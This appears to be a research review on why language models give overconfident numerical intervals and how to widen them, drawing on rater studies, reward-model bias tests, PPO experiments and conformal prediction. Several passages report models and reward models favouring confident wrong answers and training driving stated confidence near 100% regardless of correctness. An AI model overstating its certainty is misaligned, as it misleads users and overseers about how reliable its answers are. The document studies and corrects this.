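Gaertig and Simmons distinguished between an adviser who seems unsure and advice that states uncertainty, which earlier studies had often combined. Their 2018 paper *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* covers 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom predicted sports results. Some advisers began by admitting they were not sure. Others gave a probability, such as a 57% chance that a baseball team would win, or a range, such as 197 to 217 total points in a basketball game.

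People gave lower ratings to advisers who said they were not sure, but not to advisers who gave ranges or probabilities. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice included uncertainty. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that, as an exception, people disliked an otherwise confident adviser adding "probably".

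Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested intervals more directly in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...*, with 12 studies and 17,615 participants. In 11 studies, people were more likely to follow a best guess when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always significant. In the last study, people estimated how many of 100 survey respondents had given a certain answer, then chose between their own estimate and an adviser's.

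| What the adviser gave | Participants' choices that favoured the adviser | Rated accuracy of the adviser (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess only | 34.8% | 5.37 |
| Best guess and 75% interval | 40.6% | 5.67 |
| Best guess and 95% interval | 40.8% | 5.77 |

The best guesses were the same in all three conditions, so adding an interval made identical advice look more accurate. This is evidence that raters would not train a model to leave out its uncertainty.

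Gaertig and Simmons's study provides less evidence about interval width. The 75% intervals extended 5 or 6 points from the best guess and the 95% intervals 7 to 10 points, so participants who saw a wider interval also saw a higher stated confidence level. Each participant also saw only one format, whereas raters in preference training compare two answers side by side. The relevant comparison would be between two 90% intervals of different widths, which the study did not test. Its intervals also came from real data, so none was absurdly wide.

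### Why checking matters

Raters who can't check the answer could reward narrow intervals even if they don't prefer false precision. Suppose a model's estimates of a silver deficit have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50 million ounces. The model can still label an interval of any width a 90% interval. A rater who believes the label will infer that a narrower interval comes from a better-informed model. If the label were true, the average interval score (lower is better) would be 1.25 times the width, so even a rater who cares only about that score would choose the narrowest interval.

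| Width | Chance of containing the true value | Average score if the 90% label were true | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 25 | 634 |
| 50 | 38% | 63 | 446 |
| 100 | 68% | 125 | 267 |
| 164 | 90% | 206 | 206 |
| 300 | 99.7% | 376 | 301 |

A rater who trusts the label ranks these intervals in the order listed, but one who waits for the outcome and computes the score ranks the honest interval (width 164) first and the narrowest last.

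Raters who check only some answers can still reward intervals that are too narrow. Suppose they learn the true value for a share of the questions and use the actual score there, but trust the label on the rest. If they check half of the answers, the model earns the best average score with intervals that contain the true value 77% of the time. If they check a quarter, that figure falls to 52%. If they check fewer than about one in eight, the best interval has zero width.

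Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can appreciate an informative forecast at once but can judge its accuracy only later. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) likewise suggests that a wide range may seem uninformative at first but look better once people know the outcome. Preference raters normally judge an answer soon after the model writes it, so they have to judge a forecast before the outcome is known.

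The calculation assumes that raters believe the label. Someone who knows the silver market would distrust an interval only 20 million ounces wide and might reject it. So the pressure towards narrow intervals should be strongest on subjects that raters know little about.

### Hedged answers in preference data

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a mild bias against expressions of uncertainty in four datasets of preferred and rejected texts. Phrases like "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%, so raters seemed to like plain statements best.

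Plain statements still convey certainty. Zhou and colleagues found that the 25 people in their experiment relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. The numerical equivalent of a plain statement is a point estimate, so a preference for plain answers might teach a model to give a number without a range, which is a different fault from giving a range that is too narrow.

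The bias against hedging may also be partly a bias against errors. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models exam questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. If hedged answers in the preference datasets were also less often correct, raters who cared only about correctness would have rejected them more often. One of the four datasets was synthetic, so not all of the choices came from people.

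### How reward models score confidence

The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested was trained on those datasets by the OpenAssistant project, but it penalized hedging much more than the raters did. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Reward models usually learn to predict raters' choices from the difference between two scores, so a gap of 5.89 implies that raters would choose the plain answer over the hedged one 99.7% of the time. In the datasets, plain texts had an advantage of only 9%. The comparison is rough, because the test questions were unlike most of the training data, but it suggests that a reward model can exaggerate a slight preference.

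Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3 to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even if the benchmark marked that answer as the worse of its pair. When the better answer had the low score and the worse answer had the high one, the models chose the worse answer much more often.

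Leng and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data rarely contain confidence scores, so reward models probably did not learn to favour high scores from raters who compared them. The preference may extend the bias against hedging, or it may have little to do with confidence. For instance, a reward model could have learned in pretraining that a 9 on a ten-point scale usually accompanies something good.

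In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers because some reward models favoured particular numbers on a scale. They tested five reward models, including the older OpenAssistant model and one that led the current version of RewardBench. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the right answer was hedged instead, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

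Recent reward models therefore still have this bias. But the hedge in this test closely resembles the "not sure" that people disliked in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, and those same people did not object to ranges. The test can't show whether a reward model also penalizes a wide interval in an otherwise confident answer.

Fein and colleagues partly removed the bias. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separated hedged from direct answers and subtracted it. Hedged answers then fared better when the reward model was wrong about the question, while direct answers still scored higher when it was right. Overall accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. They did not train language models with the corrected scores, so it is unknown whether doing so would have improved the models' confidence.

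### What training did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues further trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a language model to earn higher scores from a reward model. They compared ordinary PPO with two corrected versions.

One correction retrained the reward model. It learned to favour high confidence on answers that raters had preferred and low confidence on answers they had rejected. The other left the reward model alone and adjusted the reward during training:

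reward = r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its stated confidence, and s is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% adds 0.8 points if the answer scores 1 point above the running average and subtracts 0.8 points if it scores 1 point below. This discourages confidence in poor answers, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, because a model that expected its answer to score above average would get the highest expected reward by stating 100%, even if it were only slightly sure.

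The table shows averages over six question sets for Llama 3 8B answering without step-by-step reasoning. The last column is the accuracy plus the calibration error. This sum equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level, and is slightly higher otherwise.

| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Approximate stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
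| Instruction tuning only | 51% | 0.43 | 94% |
| Ordinary PPO | 54% | 0.41 | 95% |
| Ordinary PPO with requests for confidence | 54% | 0.46 | 100% |
| PPO with a corrected reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 92% |
| PPO with an adjusted reward | 54% | 0.33 | 87% |

Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, counting the runs with step-by-step reasoning. The model's stated confidence rose slightly in all 12, but its accuracy usually rose more. For Mistral 7B, the calibration error mostly changed by less than two points in either direction.

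The row with requests for confidence is the best evidence that training amplifies the reward model's bias. Ordinary PPO used prompts that never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to favour. When Leng and colleagues added the request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, Llama's stated confidence rose to nearly 100% on every question set, so it barely differed between right and wrong answers. The effect on Mistral was weaker, with confidence rising from about 95% to 97%.

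But most of the overconfidence was there before preference training. The instruction-tuned Llama already had about 94% confidence and 51% accuracy. Even the better correction for the reward model's bias left a 33-point gap between confidence and accuracy. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones might be less overconfident before preference training.

### From stated confidence to interval width

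The studies of reward models and training described above examined only stated confidence and hedging phrases, not interval width. Researchers have tested width only on people, with mixed results. No direct evidence shows that a biased reward leads to narrower intervals. Merrill and colleagues compared base and tuned models on numerical forecasts, but they warn that they can't attribute the difference to preference training specifically.

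Findings are mixed on whether reward models and language-model judges favour specific or vague answers. Developers often use language models as judges in place of human raters. *OffsetBias* (2024) reports that such judges give more credit to answers with specific details, including numerical values. *BiasScope* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, used as a judge, tended to favour answers that looked more precise even when the precision was wrong. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judges favoured vague answers full of broad claims more often than people did.

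These findings are compatible if reward models penalize admissions of doubt rather than a lack of detail. A 90% interval of 50 to 300 is vague, but it doesn't express doubt in words. A reward model might penalize it as a hedge, reward it as a careful answer or ignore its width.

A direct test would be easy to run because many reward models are public. Researchers could write several answers to the same question, each giving a 90% interval with the same midpoint but a different width. Some questions should have answers that are likely to be in the reward model's training data, and others should have answers that can't be, such as forecasts. If the score rose as the interval narrowed on both kinds of question, the reward model would have the suspected bias. Human raters could judge the same answers to show whether the bias came from them.

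The results for stated confidence suggest that the training prompts matter as much as the reward model. If few prompts ask for intervals, a reward model's bias toward narrow ones would have little effect, just as the bias about confidence scores had little effect under ordinary PPO. Any narrowing would then have to generalise from other habits, such as avoiding hedges. Repeating Leng and colleagues' experiment with prompts that ask for 90% intervals would test this.

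### Grading that rewards guessing

Overconfidence could also come from tests that mark answers as simply right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, guessing would be better only when p was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues suggest changing benchmarks to penalize confident errors more than admissions of ignorance.

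In this argument, the incentive comes from the scoring rule and doesn't depend on what raters like. A program that compares an answer with a key gives no extra credit for confident wording, and a human rater may well prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. The scoring rule can affect a model directly, when training uses graded tasks, or indirectly, when developers choose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores.

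Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering, but does not directly reward it for stating high confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that a reward for correctness alone favours neither overconfidence nor underconfidence, because it does not depend on the stated confidence. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model says 60% or 99%.

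Grading can make a model's token probabilities overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. A model that chose between them in those proportions would be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while one that always gave the first answer would be right 60% of the time. Training on the grades therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. This could explain why confident errors became more common when the Tülu 3 models trained on graded tasks. It would also narrow intervals based on the spread of repeated answers.

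Right-or-wrong grading can explain why a model offers a number when it should decline, but it explains narrow intervals that the model writes itself only if the habit of committing to one answer carries over to them. If a grader marked an interval as right whenever it contained the true value, the model would do best with extremely wide intervals, the opposite of overprecision. If the grader marked only the point estimate, the interval would not affect the reward.

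## Widening the intervals after the fact or by training

Researchers can correct overprecise intervals without knowing what made them too narrow. Some methods adjust the model's answers after it gives them, and others train the model further. The kind and amount of change that works also gives a clue to the cause.

### Extending intervals by past misses

Conformal prediction resizes intervals using the model's errors on questions whose answers are already known. Epstein and colleagues used a common form, split conformal prediction, on their Fermi questions. For each past question, one calculates how far the true value y lay outside the interval from l to u:

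miss distance = the larger of l − y and y − u

The distance is negative if the interval contained the value. One then sorts the n distances from smallest to largest, takes the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and extends both ends of every new interval by that amount.

Suppose a model has given 90% intervals for 19 supply deficits. Eleven contained the true value, and the other eight missed by 3, 5, 8, 12, 20, 35, 40 and 90 million ounces. The required rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. Counting the eleven hits as zero, the 18th smallest miss is 40 million ounces. Moving each end of the silver deficit interval outward by that amount changes it from 150–200 to 110–240, which contains the actual 117.6.

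The calculation uses 20 instead of 19 because the new question is the 20th. If it resembles the old ones, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its miss distance is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 40. The method doesn't require normal errors, and it works even if the model judges its own accuracy poorly. It also shrinks intervals that are too wide, because the distance at the required rank is then negative.

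The rank given by the formula can't exceed n, the number of answered questions, so 90% intervals require at least 9 answered questions, 95% intervals at least 19, and 99% intervals at least 99.

### Fixed and proportional extensions

Extending every interval by 40 million ounces would be far too much for a market with a deficit of 2 million ounces and too little to matter for one with a deficit of 10 billion. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem because their models answered in powers of ten. Adding a fixed amount to the exponent multiplies the upper bound by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the quantity.

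Hobor and colleagues scaled the extension to the model's own interval. They divided each past error by the interval's width, took the ratio q at the required rank, and calculated:

new interval = estimate ± q × (u − l)

If a model estimates 20% with an interval of 17–23%, and q is 3, the new interval is 2–38%. An interval centred on its estimate becomes 2q times as wide. Hobor and colleagues found that q was typically between 2 and 5 and described the widening as two- to fivefold, but by their formula it is four- to tenfold. The larger figures agree better with the widening factors calculated earlier from their coverage results, such as 3.5 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7 for GPT-5.2.

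Widening intervals in proportion to their width is an improvement only if the model gives wider intervals when it is less accurate. One badly placed narrow interval can also distort the scaling. If a model answers 20% with an interval of 19.9–20.1% and the truth is 30%, the error is 50 times the interval's width.

A single answer of this kind could have determined the correction for a whole group. Hobor and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset, using 30% of at most 100 answers. With 30 answers, the required rank at the 95% level is 30, so the largest ratio alone determines the correction. They also accepted groups with as few as 15 answers, although the formula needs at least 19.

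Neither team tried both kinds of extension on the same answers, so it is unknown whether the models' own widths contributed anything useful to the corrected intervals.

### What the gains reveal

The correction in the study by Hobor and colleagues raised coverage from between 9% and 44% to near 95% in most groups. The one used by Epstein and colleagues brought coverage close to the stated level for all three commercial models. For GPT-4o-mini, the average interval score at the 99% level fell from 237.6 to 109.0. Across the three models, the score fell by an average of 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

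Conformal prediction would correct the coverage of almost any intervals. Even a model that answered every percentage question with "40 to 60" would reach 95% coverage after the correction, provided that the new questions resembled the old ones. Hobor and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that the overconfidence is systematic, though they take it as confirmation.

The lower interval score was nearly inevitable too. The score penalizes both width and misses, so the fixed extension with the best average score is the one that produces the stated coverage. A model that starts far below that coverage is bound to improve, and the size of the improvement measures how bad its original intervals were.

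The results establish that errors on one set of questions predict the size of errors on another, but not that every interval is too narrow by the same factor. The range of q from 2 to 5 suggests that different groups needed different corrections, although some of that variation must be chance because each correction depends on one extreme answer. A stricter test would fit the correction on one subject and apply it to another. If the factor for salaries also corrected the intervals for health statistics, a general tendency to make intervals too narrow by that factor would be a plausible explanation.

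### Limits of the guarantee

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average, not for each question or kind of question. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, corrected 90% intervals could contain the true value for 99% of the easy questions and 81% of the hard ones. In QuantSightBench, where coverage fell as the quantities grew, applying the same correction to every question would probably leave the intervals for the largest quantities too narrow.

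The coverage guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of past questions that might have been collected. With 19 past questions, there is about a 5% chance that the corrected 90% intervals will contain fewer than 77% of new values. With 500, there is about a 5% chance that they will contain fewer than 88%.

Those answered questions must involve the same model, prompt and subject, so the method can't be used for a one-off question about something new. The assumption that new questions resemble old ones is especially doubtful for forecasts, because a correction fitted during a calm year will be too small in a crisis.

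Intervals that achieve their stated coverage may also be too wide to be useful. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied several conformal methods to ratings by language-model judges. Two of the methods reached 90% coverage, but on one dataset their intervals were more than 3 points wide. On a scale from 1 to 5, such an interval would exclude less than a quarter of the scale. Another method came within a percentage point of 90% with narrower intervals, so some of that width was avoidable.

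A similar problem affects corrections to stated confidence. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) used past answers to map each confidence level a model stated to a more realistic one, which cut the expected calibration error on a set of factual questions from 0.618 to 0.029. But a low calibration error doesn't guarantee that the corrected levels help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Intervals from token probabilities

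Epstein and colleagues also tried to avoid needing questions with known answers by estimating GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty from its token probabilities. They asked the model for a single whole number, the exponent of ten, and recorded the 20 most likely first tokens. They kept the tokens that were whole numbers and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. They then selected numbers, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passed the stated confidence level. The interval ran from the smallest selected number to the largest.

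| Stated level | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written intervals | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Coverage improved greatly at every level, but the interval score got worse at 90%, possibly because of how the interval is built. Suppose a model gives exponent 13 a probability of 50%, 14 a probability of 25%, 12 a probability of 10% and 3 a probability of 6%. The first three add up to only 85%, so a 90% interval also has to include 3. It then runs from 3 to 14, which is 5.5 times as wide as the interval from 12 to 14.

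Building good intervals from token probabilities therefore requires more than adding up the probabilities of the most likely answers. The method also needs more of these probabilities than the other two commercial models provided. It uses the probabilities from before the model has done any written reasoning.

### Merging several answers

Bahaj and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and combined the intervals. The union runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. They also showed GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier intervals, presented as answers from a group of people, and asked it to choose the most likely one and propose a better one. The table gives hit rates averaged over stated confidence levels from 60% to 95%.

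| Questions | One interval | Average of three | Union of three | Union of nine | Newly proposed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 18% | 19% | 34% | 55% | 15% |
| Medical | 60% | 57% | 71% | 82% | 51% |
| General knowledge | 68% | 65% | 76% | 85% | 59% |

A union can't have a lower hit rate than the intervals it contains, so a gain was to be expected. The size of the gain depends on how much the replies varied between attempts, and identical replies would have produced none. Averaging the bounds did slightly worse than a single interval on two of the three sets, probably because one extreme reply can pull the average away from the correct answer. If a model answers a question about vaccine doses with 2–4 twice and 50–80 once, the average is 18–29, which misses the correct answer of three. The union, 2–80, contains the answer but is too wide to be useful.

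Merging intervals also partly tests the perception-tunnel hypothesis, in which each reply draws on a randomly placed slice of the right distribution. If the slice holds a share β of that distribution, joining three intervals should add (1 − β)/2 to the coverage. Given the hit rates of single 90% intervals, unions of three should reach 77% on medical questions, 80% on general knowledge and 58% on financial questions, but they reached only 71%, 76% and 35%, respectively. The replies shared more of their errors than the hypothesis predicts, although exam questions are a poor fit for it.

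The number of intervals merged into a union isn't tied to the stated confidence level, so the method doesn't aim for any particular coverage. Bahaj and colleagues also don't report how wide the unions became. Conformal prediction could resize the unions to match the stated level, using questions with known answers.

Self-refinement hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's hit rate when the model chose among its earlier intervals, but lowered it on all three sets when the model proposed new ones. The prompt asked for the most likely answer, which may have encouraged the model to narrow its range when the disagreement among its earlier intervals should have made it less certain.

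### Training on the spread of answers

Qin and Andriushchenko point out that conformal prediction wraps an existing predictor and doesn't show whether a model can produce calibrated intervals by itself. They suggest training models with their logarithmic interval score as the reward, but leave this to future work. Published experiments have tried a similar approach, rewarding the spread of a model's repeated answers.

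Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, based their reward on the continuous ranked probability score. For a set of sampled answers to one question, it is:

reward = ½ × (average distance between two answers) − (average distance from the true value)

Each answer's reward is the difference it makes to the reward for the whole set. In the paper's example, the true value is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. A reward based on squared error would rank 8 last. Under the new reward, 4 and 8 each receive 0.36, while 3 receives only 0.11. The 8 receives this much because it is the only answer above the true value.

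Training on squared error pushes the model to give the expected value every time, even when the true value is uncertain, because any variation adds to the average penalty. Right-or-wrong grading similarly concentrates probability on the most likely answer.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on five datasets covering the running time and memory use of code and three properties of molecules. They built 90% intervals from repeated answers and measured the gap between actual and stated coverage.

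| Training | Average coverage gap, five datasets | Rank correlation, running time (higher is better) | Error, fat solubility (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on true values | 15 points | 0.61 | 0.820 |
| Squared-error reward | 42 points | 0.60 | 0.822 |
| Distribution reward | 3 points | 0.66 | 0.776 |

Calibration therefore improved without any loss of accuracy. But the narrowing of the gap to 3 points was not due to training alone, because the team also rescaled the spread of the answers afterward, in the same way for all three methods. Rescaling can't help a model that always repeats one number, because its answers have no spread, and this may explain the result for squared error.

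The answers were probably still too close together before rescaling. For running times, the range from the lowest to the highest answer contained the true value for 53.6% of the programs, up from 37.7%. The team sampled 12 answers per program during training, and the range of 12 draws from a calibrated distribution would contain the true value about 85% of the time.

Another approach gives the model a new output layer that produces percentiles directly. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025) trains such a layer on the pinball loss, which penalizes an error in a single percentile. The sum of the penalties for the 5th and 95th percentiles equals the interval score divided by 20, so minimizing their sum also minimizes the interval score. However, the model no longer writes its answer as text. Park and colleagues trained a separate output layer on this loss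 and found it less accurate than their own method on both tasks they compared.

The reward has to penalize both width and misses. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026), which concerns a model for data tables instead of text, combines the interval score with separate terms for coverage and width. According to the paper, rewarding coverage alone can produce excessively wide intervals, while rewarding short intervals too strongly can lower coverage.

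### Training on rounded and incomplete numbers

Ordinary training can teach a model false precision. Many measurements are rounded, and a laboratory may report only that a value exceeds the highest concentration it tested. Developers who need a single target number either discard such reports or replace each with a representative value, which the model learns to reproduce.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, instead reward the total probability a model gives to all values compatible with the report. For a value known to lie between 440 and 449, this is the probability that the first digit is 4, multiplied by the probability that the second is 4 given the first. The third digit gets no target, so the model learns only the digits the evidence supports. For a range such as 237–684, the calculation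 needs only the digit probabilities along the two endpoints, not a list of all 448 values.

The same calculation gives exact percentiles for numbers with several digits, which would avoid the stray-value problem in the Fermi intervals. Yan and colleagues report more accurate distributions of code running times with two models. But their method changes the probabilities behind the answer, so a model trained this way might still write intervals that are too narrow.

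### Transfer to other questions

Park and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same kind of quantity. In a small synthetic task, their method followed the pattern beyond the range of the training inputs better than the other training methods did, but this does not show that a model trained on molecules would give better intervals for salaries.

Other rewards have transferred further. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to predict quantities in healthcare and finance, with a reward based on the size of the error. They reused the critic, the part of the training system that predicts an answer's reward, as a measure of confidence. The critic's score tracked the quality of predictions better than token probabilities or stated confidence, even when the language or domain changed. The critic doesn't produce an interval, but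 a proportional conformal extension could use its score in place of the width of the model's own interval.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracted the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, from a reward for correct answers. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%. Training with this reward improved calibration on the training subjects and on others, with no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging for numerical intervals, but the experiment tested confidence in right-or-wrong answers.

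It is also unclear whether training works better than an external correction. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a separate calibrator that outperformed training designed for forecasting, and calls for comparisons that use the same data, model and computing budget. *Calibrate-Then-Act* suggests that a model trained for a long time on a set of questions may memorize the answers instead of learning how often it is wrong, which could make training less effective.

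### Why a repair does not identify the cause

Successfully widening a model's intervals does not show why they were too narrow. Conformal prediction uses only the model's final answers and the true values, so the same misses lead to the same widening whether the intervals became narrow in pretraining, in preference training or because of the prompt. Success in training with a new reward doesn't identify the cause either, because a model could learn to widen its ranges whether it picked up narrow ones from human writing, from raters or from a biased reward model.

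Researchers would learn more from the size of the correction if they fitted it separately after each stage of training. Suppose they had to double the width of the intervals after instruction tuning and quadruple it after preference training, while the model's errors stayed the same. Preference training would then have halved the width of the model's uncorrected intervals.
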